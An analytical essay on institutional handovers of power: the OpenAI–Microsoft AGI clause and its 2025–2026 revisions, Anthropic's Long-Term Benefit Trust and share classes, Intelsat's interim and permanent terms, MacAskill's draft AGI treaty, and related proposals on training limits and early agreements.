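Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner since 2019 and had invested more than $13 billion in it by 2025. Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology and received a share of its revenue. But OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and observers saw this as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that the decision belonged to OpenAI's board.

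Microsoft therefore held the rights, OpenAI would receive them, and the board's finding would trigger the handover. Like Bosnia's foreign supervisors, OpenAI decided for itself whether the condition had been met, but it stood to gain from an early finding. Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a human. Its board could have argued for years about what counts as "most".

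In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more concrete test, according to a December 2024 report by the technology news site The Information, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in his history of the clause. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the contract, so it's unclear how far this test limited the discretion of OpenAI's board.

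The profit test made sense for investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI could earn them their full return, but it was a poor measure of an AI system's capability. A company could make $100 billion by selling many useful but limited systems. It could also build a system that outperformed every human worker and earn much less, if rivals sold something similar or computing costs were high. The test was also harder to check than it looked, because it depended on the *ability* to generate profits, which someone would have had to forecast.

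### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft supported the change and took a 27% stake worth about $135 billion.

Under terms that Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI both published on their websites, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although it would spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft's licence to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models that had reached AGI, so a declaration could no longer cut Microsoft off from them.

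According to a summary by Lockwood, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The revenue share had no published end date, and its end still depended entirely on the panel.

Another term shows how easily a condition can go out of date. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies set these limits well above the computing used to train the leading models of 2025, but unless the contract raised them over time, they would have become more restrictive as each generation of models needed more computing.

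### What an expert panel can certify

TechRadar notes that the joint announcement said only that a panel would verify OpenAI's declaration. It did not specify who would choose the experts, which definition they would apply or what would happen if they disagreed.

The panel could reject a premature claim of AGI, but it could act only after OpenAI had made one. This suited the contract, because a verified declaration would have benefited OpenAI by ending the revenue share. It would suit a temporary AI project much less well. If the project had to declare AGI before it gave up power, its leaders could stay in office by not declaring it. A panel overseeing such a project would need the right to open an inquiry on its own initiative and to examine models the project had not released.

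Independent experts would also have been hard to find. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or depend on them for research funding. OpenAI, Microsoft and their investors would each have gained or lost a great deal of money on the panel's verdict. The two companies could have agreed to let each reject some candidates, or to draw the panel by lot from a longer list.

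Even honest experts could disagree by years about when a system meets a definition such as OpenAI's, because a model may be excellent at some kinds of work and unreliable at others. Drafters of an AGI treaty face the same problem. Tests agreed in advance would reduce the disagreement but could go out of date, as in the invented example of the six governments. Letting a panel update the tests avoids this but gives the panel's members more power.

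### The April 2026 terms

The October terms lasted six months. In February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that nothing in the announcements changed their agreement. But the agreement was being strained by a deal in which Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI would use Amazon's chips for some of its work. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the deal but took no legal action.

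OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again on 27 April. Microsoft (2026) said this would give both companies more predictability and flexibility. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue at the same percentage through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
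|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, with some exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap |
| Where OpenAI may sell its products | Some only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, until AGI | Any cloud provider, but usually on Azure first |

The clause became outdated partly because the rights attached to it had grown so valuable. A disagreement over the meaning of AGI would have affected a young research partnership in 2019, but by 2025 it could have affected a stake worth $135 billion and the cloud business built around OpenAI's models. As AI systems improved, a declaration of AGI became more plausible, and each company had more reason to fear that the other would exploit the wording. Using dates instead of that wording removed this risk for both companies.

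OpenAI was already running the business, so its readiness to receive the rights was never a problem. The companies were also able to amend the agreement, because each had something to offer in return for the other's consent. In October, Microsoft gained its stake and a longer licence, and OpenAI completed its restructuring. In April, OpenAI became free to sell through any cloud provider, and Microsoft stopped sharing its revenue with OpenAI.

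The two companies agreed to the change without anyone else having a say. If the clause was meant to protect the public by keeping the most powerful systems out of an ordinary commercial licence, their agreement gave up that protection. Governments could still regulate those systems, but only by law. The drafters of a handover by an AI project would have to decide who, besides the holder and the recipient, must agree to a change.

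### How Anthropic's trust is meant to work

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023 it changed its charter to create Class T shares, which only the Long-Term Benefit Trust may hold. These shares earn no money, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors.

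*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a gradual handover in which the trustees would at first choose one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, a majority. Each step would follow the passage of time or the reaching of a milestone, and Anthropic described the milestones as based on funding.

The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic and with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health.

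Because trustees choose their own successors, investors cannot fill the trust with friendly candidates. But if a government or a company gained influence over the trustees, they could keep electing successors loyal to it. Only someone with power over the trust itself could then correct this.

### How many directors the trust has chosen

By late 2026 the trust had chosen four directors, and three of them were still serving at the last public count. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the board's seven seats as of 7 October. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, represented the common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi represented investors with preferred shares. The other four seats belonged to the trust. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Trump White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan,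 who runs the drug company Novartis, held three of them. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

Anthropic had said in April, when Narasimhan joined, that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of the board, which had by then grown from five seats to seven. The trust reached this last step of its schedule about three years after its creation. It's less clear whether the first two steps came on time. Anthropic deserves credit for the outcome, since its financial success had by then made control of the board far more valuable than in 2023.

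The majority lasted about a month. Once Kreps left, the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats, and loops notes that the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the board had split between the trust's directors and the others, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote. There is no public sign that this happened, and directors do not have to vote with whoever chose them. But the trust, the recipient of power in this case, exists partly to check the company's leaders, and in October it had still not used its power to fill the seat that would have prevented such a tie.

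Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned public share sale, states that the trust's directors will be a majority of the *authorised* board. That number includes empty seats, so the trust's directors may not have a majority at a meeting if some of their seats are vacant. A deadline for filling vacancies could have reduced this risk, as could removing the chief executive's tie-break while a trust seat is empty.

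### The power to overrule the trustees

A sufficiently large majority of Anthropic's shareholders can reportedly change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's reason was that nobody had tried such a structure, so the company might need to correct it.

Outsiders cannot check how easily shareholders could override or dissolve the trust. loops found no provision in the company's charter, which Anthropic had amended in September, that lets other shareholders override the trust. Class T shares can become ordinary shares, but only with the trust's agreement and large majorities of several other classes. Any power to dissolve the trust must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had also not published a separate voting agreement that may restrict the trust's choice of directors. loops called on the company to release both.

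Under the planned share sale, the seven co-founders would also receive one special share, Class F, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each remaining founder would have one vote on how to use that share. Another special class, for employees, would vote only on limited matters. The critic thezvi concludes from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He adds that each employee's votes would depend almost entirely on how many shares they had pledged to charity.

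On this account, the people who could overrule the trustees include the people the trustees are supposed to restrain. The founders run the company, and the employees work for them. Even if the founders never used this power, trustees might avoid a serious confrontation they expected to lose. Employees might refuse to support the founders in such a dispute, particularly if they joined because of the company's stated purpose, but then the check on management would come from the staff rather than the trust.

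Anthropic can reasonably reply that a trust nobody could overrule would repeat the mistake of Cyprus's unamendable articles and put a very valuable company under a handful of people who choose their own successors. Shareholders who wanted only profit would also be dangerous judges of when to overrule the trust. By this reasoning, founders are safer judges, and the filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But any holder of power could make the same claim, and the public has no independent way to test it.

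Having an override is therefore easier to justify than giving it to shareholders. Anthropic could have required an outside body, such as a court or a second group of trustees, to approve shareholders' changes to the trust. It could at least publish the size of the majority required. Under the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, the company that stood to lose from a change had to consent to it, but Anthropic's trustees reportedly have no such protection.

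### When the founders leave

The October filing sets up another handover, from the founders to whoever governs after them. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, says that once most co-founders have gone and their special share has ended, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then need more than one round of elections to replace most of the directors. The filing also provides for the trust's shares to disappear, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the company's mission obtained those shares, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

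Thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but doubts that it is suited to the job. He thinks it still looks like a body for good corporate governance, without a focus on AI safety. The directors it has chosen built their careers in entertainment, medicine and government, which gives his view some support. Anthropic would answer that running a large organisation under public scrutiny is relevant experience, and that two of those directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. But neither built his career in AI research, so the committee probably depends on Anthropic's staff to explain the technical risks.

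The trigger for this handover is also badly matched to its purpose, because the founders' departure doesn't show how dangerous Anthropic's models are or whether the trustees are ready to take over. Thezvi expects the founders' share to end well after the date Anthropic anticipates for the singularity, the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. If he is right, the founders will keep their special vote through the years when an independent check would matter most.

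## Intelsat and the AGI treaty modelled on it

After the planned share sale, Anthropic's founders would keep just over half of the votes on general shareholder matters. In 1964, another American company, Comsat, began with 61% of the votes in Intelsat, the international organisation that ran a worldwide network of communications satellites. Comsat also managed the network. Under new terms that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and Comsat's job as manager ended six years later.

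MacAskill modelled his draft treaty for an international AGI project on Intelsat. Like Intelsat, the project would start under interim terms with an American majority, but his draft leaves out most of the provisions that helped Intelsat's other members get better terms later.

### The interim terms of 1964

Governments began signing the interim agreement in Washington on 20 August 1964. A companion agreement set out what each government or telephone authority would pay (both texts in UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The governments wanted a single worldwide network as soon as possible, "pending the working out of definitive arrangements". COMSAT News (1969) explained that satellite technology was developing fast and that nobody could have foreseen all the factors.

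Comsat, a private company the US government had set up under a 1962 law, took 61% of the costs, ownership and votes. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany had 6.1% each, and fifteen smaller signatories shared the remaining 18.4%. New members would reduce everyone's share in proportion, but together they could take no more than 17%. Their joining could therefore reduce Comsat's share only to about 50.6%, which was still a majority.

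On routine matters Comsat could outvote everyone else, provided enough other members attended the meeting. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellites, the main budgets and the price of using the network, needed supporters whose combined share exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points. Comsat therefore needed partners with at least 12.5% between them, and France and West Germany together held only 12.2%. The other members held 39% in total, so they could block Comsat on these decisions but could never pass one against it.

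As manager, Comsat designed, bought and operated the satellites under policies set by a committee of members. It needed the committee's approval for contracts above $500,000, but it held most of the committee's votes and so had great influence over its own supervision.

Article IX set a timetable for replacing these terms. By 1 January 1969, the committee had to send every government a report on permanent arrangements, representing "all shades of opinion". The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the members would aim to have new terms in force by 1 January 1970. Article IX went further than the Allies' 1949 promise to review their powers in West Germany, because it also fixed part of the outcome. Membership had to stay open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union, the new terms had to protect existing investments, and every member had to have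 a chance to help decide general policy.

If the members missed the target date, the interim terms would simply continue until new ones took effect. Delay therefore favoured Comsat.

### The terms that replaced them

The United States at first planned to give up little control. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American position paper, describes proposals from October 1967 that kept Comsat as manager "at least for the present" and added an annual assembly of members "generally of low key importance". One of the *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) argued that Intelsat had worked effectively with Comsat signing contracts on its behalf and could continue to do so.

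The negotiators took until 1971 to finish the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971). It tied each member's votes on a new board to its use of the satellites, up to a limit of 40%, and divided any votes above the limit equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. A member with 40% could therefore block a decision under the two-thirds rule, but nearly all the other governors together could overrule it. Each state had one vote in the assembly.

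The agreement handed over management in steps. Comsat received a six-year management contract, ending in February 1979. The board had to begin studying permanent arrangements within a year and report within four, using advice from at least three management consultancies in different parts of the world. The assembly had to choose a structure within five years. A director general would take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat for about its last two years as manager. The new management therefore had time to learn the work while Comsat was still doing it, unlike the Afghan air force with its American mechanics.

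The agreement also had a workable amendment process. Once the assembly approved a change, it took effect if two thirds of the states ratified it and together held two thirds of the investment, or if 85% of the states ratified it, regardless of their investment. The United States therefore could not block an amendment that almost every other state wanted.

The agreement nearly failed to take effect. It needed ratification by two thirds of the interim members, holding two thirds of the interim shares, and had to enter into force within eighteen months of opening for signature. It did so on 12 February 1973, eight days before the deadline. If the members had missed the deadline, the interim terms would have stayed in place and Comsat would have kept its majority.

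### Why the United States gave ground

Neither agreement explains the American concessions, so the reasons have to be inferred from what each side could do without the other. Comsat could not run a worldwide business without the other members, because a satellite call needs an earth station at each end, and foreign governments or telephone authorities controlled access to the far end. According to *Intelsat Conference Public Relations* (1969), membership had grown from 11 countries in 1964 to 65, and the members accounted for 95% of all international communications by satellite, cable or other means.

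Any member could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed, including its share of contracts already signed. Several members leaving together could have built a rival network, though at great expense. The 1971 agreement also let members set up separate international satellites. They had to consult the assembly first, partly to avoid serious economic harm to Intelsat, but the assembly could only make recommendations.

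The United States also wanted a large membership for political reasons. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes Intelsat's founding as part of a wider American attempt to win hearts and minds. Members walking out of a conference would have damaged that effort.

Article IX helped by setting a time for the negotiations. The United States would have broken its word to dozens of governments if it had not called the conference. But it also had a strong position, because it could keep the old terms by blocking new ones. This probably explains why the negotiations ran more than a year and a half past their target, not counting ratification.

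The concessions also did little harm to the United States. Intelsat's headquarters stayed in Washington, Comsat kept its contract until 1979, and the country could still cast up to 40% of the votes. Losing its majority reduced American control over a commercial service but did not make the country less safe. A government that controlled the only AGI project would give up much more by making similar concessions.

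### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's proposal, in a January 2026 Forethought note, has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The production of advanced chips depends on the last four. Other countries, including China, could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Members would train large AI models only with the project's approval, and one or more companies would build AGI under contract.

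The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% together. Another 10% would go to all countries that obey the limits on training, and new members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would follow shares, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone, as Comsat could in 1964. MacAskill accepts this because he thinks the United States would not join otherwise, and because the likely alternative is American domination without partners.

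Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company, setting constraints on the AI's values, releasing models, amending the treaty and enforcing its rules. If the project counted every share, the United States would need about 14.7 percentage points beyond its own share, and the other eight founders' combined 15% would be just enough if they all agreed.

Companies that buy shares would get no votes, however, and the draft does not specify whether their shares count towards the total. If companies bought all 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. The United States could then take major decisions and amend the treaty alone. The main text of the proposal prevents this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits that rule.

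Even under the stricter reading, the other members could never win a vote to enforce the treaty against the United States, because they would hold at most 48% of the votes. MacAskill takes this danger seriously, and the proposal relies on physical safeguards against it. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, engineers would also encrypt the models and give each founding member part of the key. Decryption would require two thirds of the nine founders, so any four could prevent it.

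These safeguards would give the smaller founders power that doesn't depend on votes. But a model has to be decrypted to run, at least inside the chips, and half of the chips would be on American territory, so the keys would protect stored models better than running ones. The draft treaty contains neither the keys nor the kill switches, so the founders would have to add them.

### If nobody agrees on new terms

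The draft treaty's preamble makes the whole arrangement interim. Definitive arrangements are due within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If members disagree about whether AGI exists, an expert committee decides.

| | Intelsat's interim terms, 1964 | Intelsat's permanent terms, 1973 | Draft AGI treaty, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member's votes | 61% at first | 40% at most | 52% |
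| When new terms are due | Target of 1 January 1970 | No date | Five years after AGI, or 2045 |
| If members agree on no new terms | Interim terms continue | Does not arise | Not stated |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Three months' notice | Not stated |
| Amending | No article in the main agreement | Two thirds of states and of investment, or 85% of states | Two thirds of votes |

The appendix has no rule for a missed deadline. The simplest reading is that the interim terms would continue, as Intelsat's did, because the deadline applies to making new arrangements and nothing in the draft ends the old ones. The United States could then keep its 52% by rejecting every proposal. Others could seek to remove that share only by arguing that the United States had failed to negotiate in good faith.

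Another reading is that the project's authority ends with the deadline. This would put pressure on the United States to agree, but the draft doesn't provide for what would follow. The organisation owns the models and the members host the data centres, so each government might end up with whatever was on its territory. The ban on training outside the project would presumably lapse too, and the race the project was meant to prevent could restart among states that now knew how to build AGI. An AI system enforcing the treaty would need to know which reading was right, and the founders might not agree by then.

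The draft doesn't settle how members would adopt the definitive arrangements either. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so replacing it should logically need at least a two-thirds majority. But the list of major decisions doesn't mention definitive arrangements, and anything not on the list needs only a simple majority. An American government could claim the right to write the permanent terms alone. The draft also doesn't require anyone to prepare a report or call a conference, both of which Article IX required for Intelsat.

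It is unclear whether a member unhappy with this could leave. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets states leave a treaty without a withdrawal clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Lawyers could argue that an interim treaty does imply a right to leave, but Intelsat's members had that right in writing, and much of their bargaining power probably came from the threat to use it.

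### The three failures

The trigger could easily become obsolete. MacAskill sets a high bar for AGI: it must beat people at any level of expertise on both ability and cost. If manual work counts, AI systems might outperform every scientist and military planner years before robots could cheaply do a plumber's job. The project could hold overwhelming power during that time, before the five-year period had begun.

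The 2045 date limits that delay but can force the members to decide too early. If AGI arrives in 2030, they have until 2035. If it arrives in 2044, they have at most a year or so. If it hasn't arrived by 2045, they must write permanent rules for a technology nobody has seen, which the interim arrangement was supposed to avoid.

The expert committee might not help. Appointing its members isn't on the list of major decisions, so the American majority could presumably choose them. Under the draft, the committee decides only "if necessary", but the draft doesn't specify who judges whether it is. Like the panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, the committee might have to wait for a request from a party that benefits from not making one.

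The draft names no recipient, so it is harder to assess whether the recipient would be ready. The definitive arrangements could transfer the project to a broader world body or keep the existing members in power. MacAskill concedes that the founding group does not represent most of the world's population and is unjust to them, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible start. Countries outside the group would receive money and access to AI services, but a small country's part of the reserved shares would be far below the 1% of investment required for a seat on the board. Most governments would therefore reach the negotiations with no experience of running the project. Intelsat, by contrast, had a director general at work before Comsat's contract ended.

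The draft is easier to amend than Cyprus's constitution, since two thirds of the votes can change any term. The members could replace an outdated test for AGI, and the draft already lets the project adjust its limit on training as technology changes. But the same power would let the United States and its closest partners move the 2045 date to 2065. The countries waiting outside the project would have the least say in such a change, although they have the most to lose from it. As Intelsat's amendment rules suggest, the treaty could require a large majority of states as well as of shares for any change to the deadline.

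### Finke's limit and its default

The limit on AI training that Finke recommended in July 2026 has a default that the draft treaty lacks. The limit would end after five years unless the signatories had accepted conditions for relaxing it or agreed to the two-year extension. Those conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.

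He judged possible conditions by their accuracy, verifiability, preservation of sovereignty and precedent. A condition preserves sovereignty if it leaves states a plausible way out should their view of AI change, and it has precedent if it has succeeded in earlier agreements.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
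| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Finke ranked accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, because he assumed that governments would come to fear AI as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they feared it less, they would probably care more about keeping their freedom to act. The grades are one researcher's judgment, and some are rough. For example, the table grades having no condition "medium" on precedent, but his discussion calls it low.

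Finke also allowed a state to withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He had in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would have time to respond before the newcomer overtook them. He advised leaving out the withdrawal clause if no such country exists, because such clauses have harmed other treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many governments still don't recognise North Korea's departure from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

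His default suits a limit on training better than a handover. When a limit expires, companies may train larger models and nobody has to transfer anything, but somebody still holds the models after a project's mandate expires. A state that withdraws from a limit is no longer bound by it, but it would lose its votes in a shared AGI project by leaving and might leave the models with members it no longer trusts. Under MacAskill's proposal, a departing founder could at least refuse to use its part of the key.

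Still, the draft treaty could borrow the two-year extension. If the members had not agreed on definitive arrangements by the deadline, the interim terms could run for two more years and then give way to a fallback, such as a 40% cap on any member's votes, so that the United States would lose something by waiting.

### A sure share or a gamble

The renegotiation might also come too late. MacAskill writes that if the United States refused to share control, other countries could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, close their markets, or build a rival project. These threats are strongest before AGI exists. Five years afterwards, AI systems might design the chips and do the work, and the United States could need its partners much less. Intelsat's members, by contrast, renegotiated while the network was spreading to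 more countries and Comsat still depended on them.

In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026), Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill's colleague at Forethought, argues for settling some things early. People can insure each other against fire only before they know whose house will burn down, and two rivals can likewise agree to share the future only while neither knows who would win.

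His main example involves the United States and China, each with 10 units of resources. One of them will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, leaving the other with one. Each has a 50% chance of winning. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

Moorhouse assumes that both governments value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On this logarithmic scale, 10,000 units score 4 and one unit scores 0. The gamble therefore scores 2 on average, the same as a certain 100 units. The deal offers 5,000 units, which is fifty times as many.

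The result depends heavily on this assumption. A government that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to accept 5,000. A leader who wanted all the power or none might prefer the gamble. Both sides also have to agree roughly on the odds, and a government confident of winning will ask for more. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the total gain from a deal falls from 98% of the resources to about 60%. At 99%, it falls to under 9%.

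The gain from a deal also tends to shrink with time. If both sides judge the odds sensibly, their estimate today already reflects everything they expect to learn, so they should expect it to stay the same on average. But a move towards certainty reduces the deal's value by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. Moorhouse concludes that both sides should want to sign as early as possible.

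The treaty's plan to leave the permanent terms until after AGI would commit the smaller founders to negotiating their share once their bargaining position had weakened. They could instead insist that the treaty fix a few permanent guarantees now, such as the cap on votes and their share of the benefits, and leave the details until later. Article IX did something similar when it guaranteed members a voice in general policy before anyone had designed the new organisation.

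Moorhouse considers agreements with an expiry date, in which the parties might divide only the resources that will be useful in the next twenty years and promise to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But under an agreement that expires, both sides would know that the stronger one will get better terms at the renegotiation. They may race for the strongest position as the date approaches, and the original deal could break down. Finke expects something similar from AI companies, which could spend the last months of a limit preparing to expand.

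Under the AGI treaty, members could not lawfully race by training their own large models. They could still strengthen their position by building data centres, recruiting the project's engineers and pressing for contracts for their own companies. A fallback that both sides found tolerable would give them less reason to do this, because a stronger position would matter less if the talks failed.

### Voiding mechanisms and caps

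Forethought's paper acknowledges that people are also most likely to get early deals wrong. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation, knew little about shares and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. The vouchers had reached citizens as planned, but most citizens were in effect unready to receive them.

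Moorhouse proposes several safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. People could be required to pass a test of understanding before signing. An impartial judge could void a deal if someone had seriously misjudged it given what they could have known at the time, but not merely because they lost the bet. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake, but rarely for poor judgment, so this would be a much broader power. The parties could also agree in advance that a future AI model may cancel the deal if it finds the deal was badly conceived. Moorhouse calls this voluntary version an easy win.

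He thinks a cap might be more robust. If nobody could commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, even a terrible deal would leave them with 90%. A cap requires no judge and no agreement about what counts as a mistake. But it also limits good deals, and the loss could be large in the great-power example, where the whole benefit comes from dividing everything.

A treaty could lock in only part of the handover, such as a cap on voting power. For example, the founders might permanently guarantee that no member will hold more than 40% of the votes, and leave the other terms open to ordinary amendment. If 40% turned out to be a poor choice, the members could still change those other terms.

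Voiding the AGI treaty would be harder than voiding a wager, which returns the stakes to both sides or stops a payment that nobody has made yet. If the project had already succeeded, cancelling the treaty could not return the members to where they started, because the models would exist and somebody would be running them. A voiding clause would therefore have to name who controls the models while the members renegotiate, and that control might be worth more than anything else in the treaty.

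## What the cases share, where they differ, and how rigid terms should be

No past handover had AI systems to enforce it, but the terms ranged from a bare promise to computer code that its authors could not stop. The table compares twelve handovers with one permanent limit on power, Germany's eternity clause.

| Case | What started the handover | Test of the recipient | Who could change the terms | What enforced them | What happened |
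|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US slave trade clause, 1787 | The date 1 January 1808 | None | Nobody before 1808 | Respect for the Constitution | A federal ban took effect on the first permitted day, after a rush of imports |
| Allied powers in West Germany, 1949 | A review within 18 months | None in writing | The Allies | Their own promise | They returned most powers by 1955 |
| Germany's eternity clause, 1949 | Nothing: it has no end | None | Nobody, unless a new constitution replaces it | The constitutional court | It still applies, and the judges have widened it |
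| Cyprus, 1960 | Independence on a set day | None | Nobody, for 48 articles | Three guarantor states, two of them on opposing sides | Joint government broke down in just over three years |
| New Caledonia, 1998 | Up to three referendums | A majority of voters | The French Parliament | French courts | One side boycotted the third vote, and the transitional institutions survived |
| Afghanistan, 2020 | A date 14 months ahead | None | In practice, the United States | Nobody | The troops left four months late, and the government fell first |
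| Bosnia, 2008 | Seven conditions | The same conditions | The supervising governments | The same governments | The supervisor's office is still open |
| Compound, 2021 | The company's own decision | None | Token holders, after at least seven days | Code | Faulty payments continued for over a week |
| Beanstalk, 2022 | A two-thirds vote and a 24-hour wait | Holding enough votes | Token holders | Code | An attacker borrowed a majority and took the assets |
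| Ethereum rollups, since 2022 | Meeting published standards | Tests of the code and its safeguards | L2BEAT, which rates them | Reputation | The largest had not finished by mid-2026 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, until 2026 | A finding that OpenAI had reached AGI | None | Both companies together | Courts | They replaced the finding with dates |
| Anthropic's trust, 2023 | Time or funding milestones | None | Reportedly, a large majority of shareholders | The company charter | The trust's directors became a majority in April 2026 and lost it in May |
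| Intelsat, 1964 | A target date of 1 January 1970 for new terms | None | The members together | The members' freedom to leave | Comsat lost its majority in 1973 |

These are well-documented cases that differ in useful ways, not a random sample. They probably overrepresent handovers that went badly, because smooth ones attract fewer inquiries and lawsuits. The share that went badly therefore can't be used to estimate how often handovers fail.

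### Patterns in the table

Holders of power mostly handed it over on the agreed date, or missed the date by months or a few years. Handovers that depended on conditions did worse, and none in the table that required a finding about readiness or capability has finished. The High Representative's office in Bosnia is still open, the largest rollups still rely on their security councils, and OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their AGI clause before anyone used it. The Allies' surveillance rights in West Germany did end on a condition, but the Germans could meet it on their own by passing a law.

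Very few handovers tested whether the recipient was ready, so there is little evidence about how a good test would perform. Bosnia shows only that a test can go on for a long time if those holding power judge it and nothing forces them to finish.

Stronger enforcement did not bring better results in these cases. Code carried out exactly both Compound's faulty payments and the Beanstalk vote won with borrowed funds, while the Allies and Comsat gave up power with little forcing them to. But they each had their own reasons to give it up. An AI project with the most capable systems might have none, in which case keeping its promise would depend on the lock alone. None of these cases shows a lock working against a holder who was determined to keep power and strong enough to try.

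The people harmed by a mistake usually had no say in correcting it. This was true of the Africans whom traders carried to Charleston, the Afghan government and the New Caledonians left off the provincial roll. If only the signatories can amend an AI handover, outsiders harmed by its mistakes will have no say either.

When the terms included no way to change them, judges in Cyprus and users of Ethereum bypassed them. AI enforcement could remove that last resort, so the written terms would need to provide a substitute.

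### How long constitutions last

Findings from larger datasets depend less on which cases are chosen. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers the constitutions of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. Of these 792 constitutions, states had replaced 518 and suspended 82. Half had ended by age 18, and about 7% lasted less than two years. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) puts the median lifespan at 19 years.

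In the 2007 study, constitutions that were easier to amend were much more likely to last. The text of an amendment procedure doesn't reliably show how hard it is to use, so the researchers estimated difficulty from how often each kind of procedure had historically led to amendments when other conditions were average. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than the mean had a 70% chance of reaching the age of fifty, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder.

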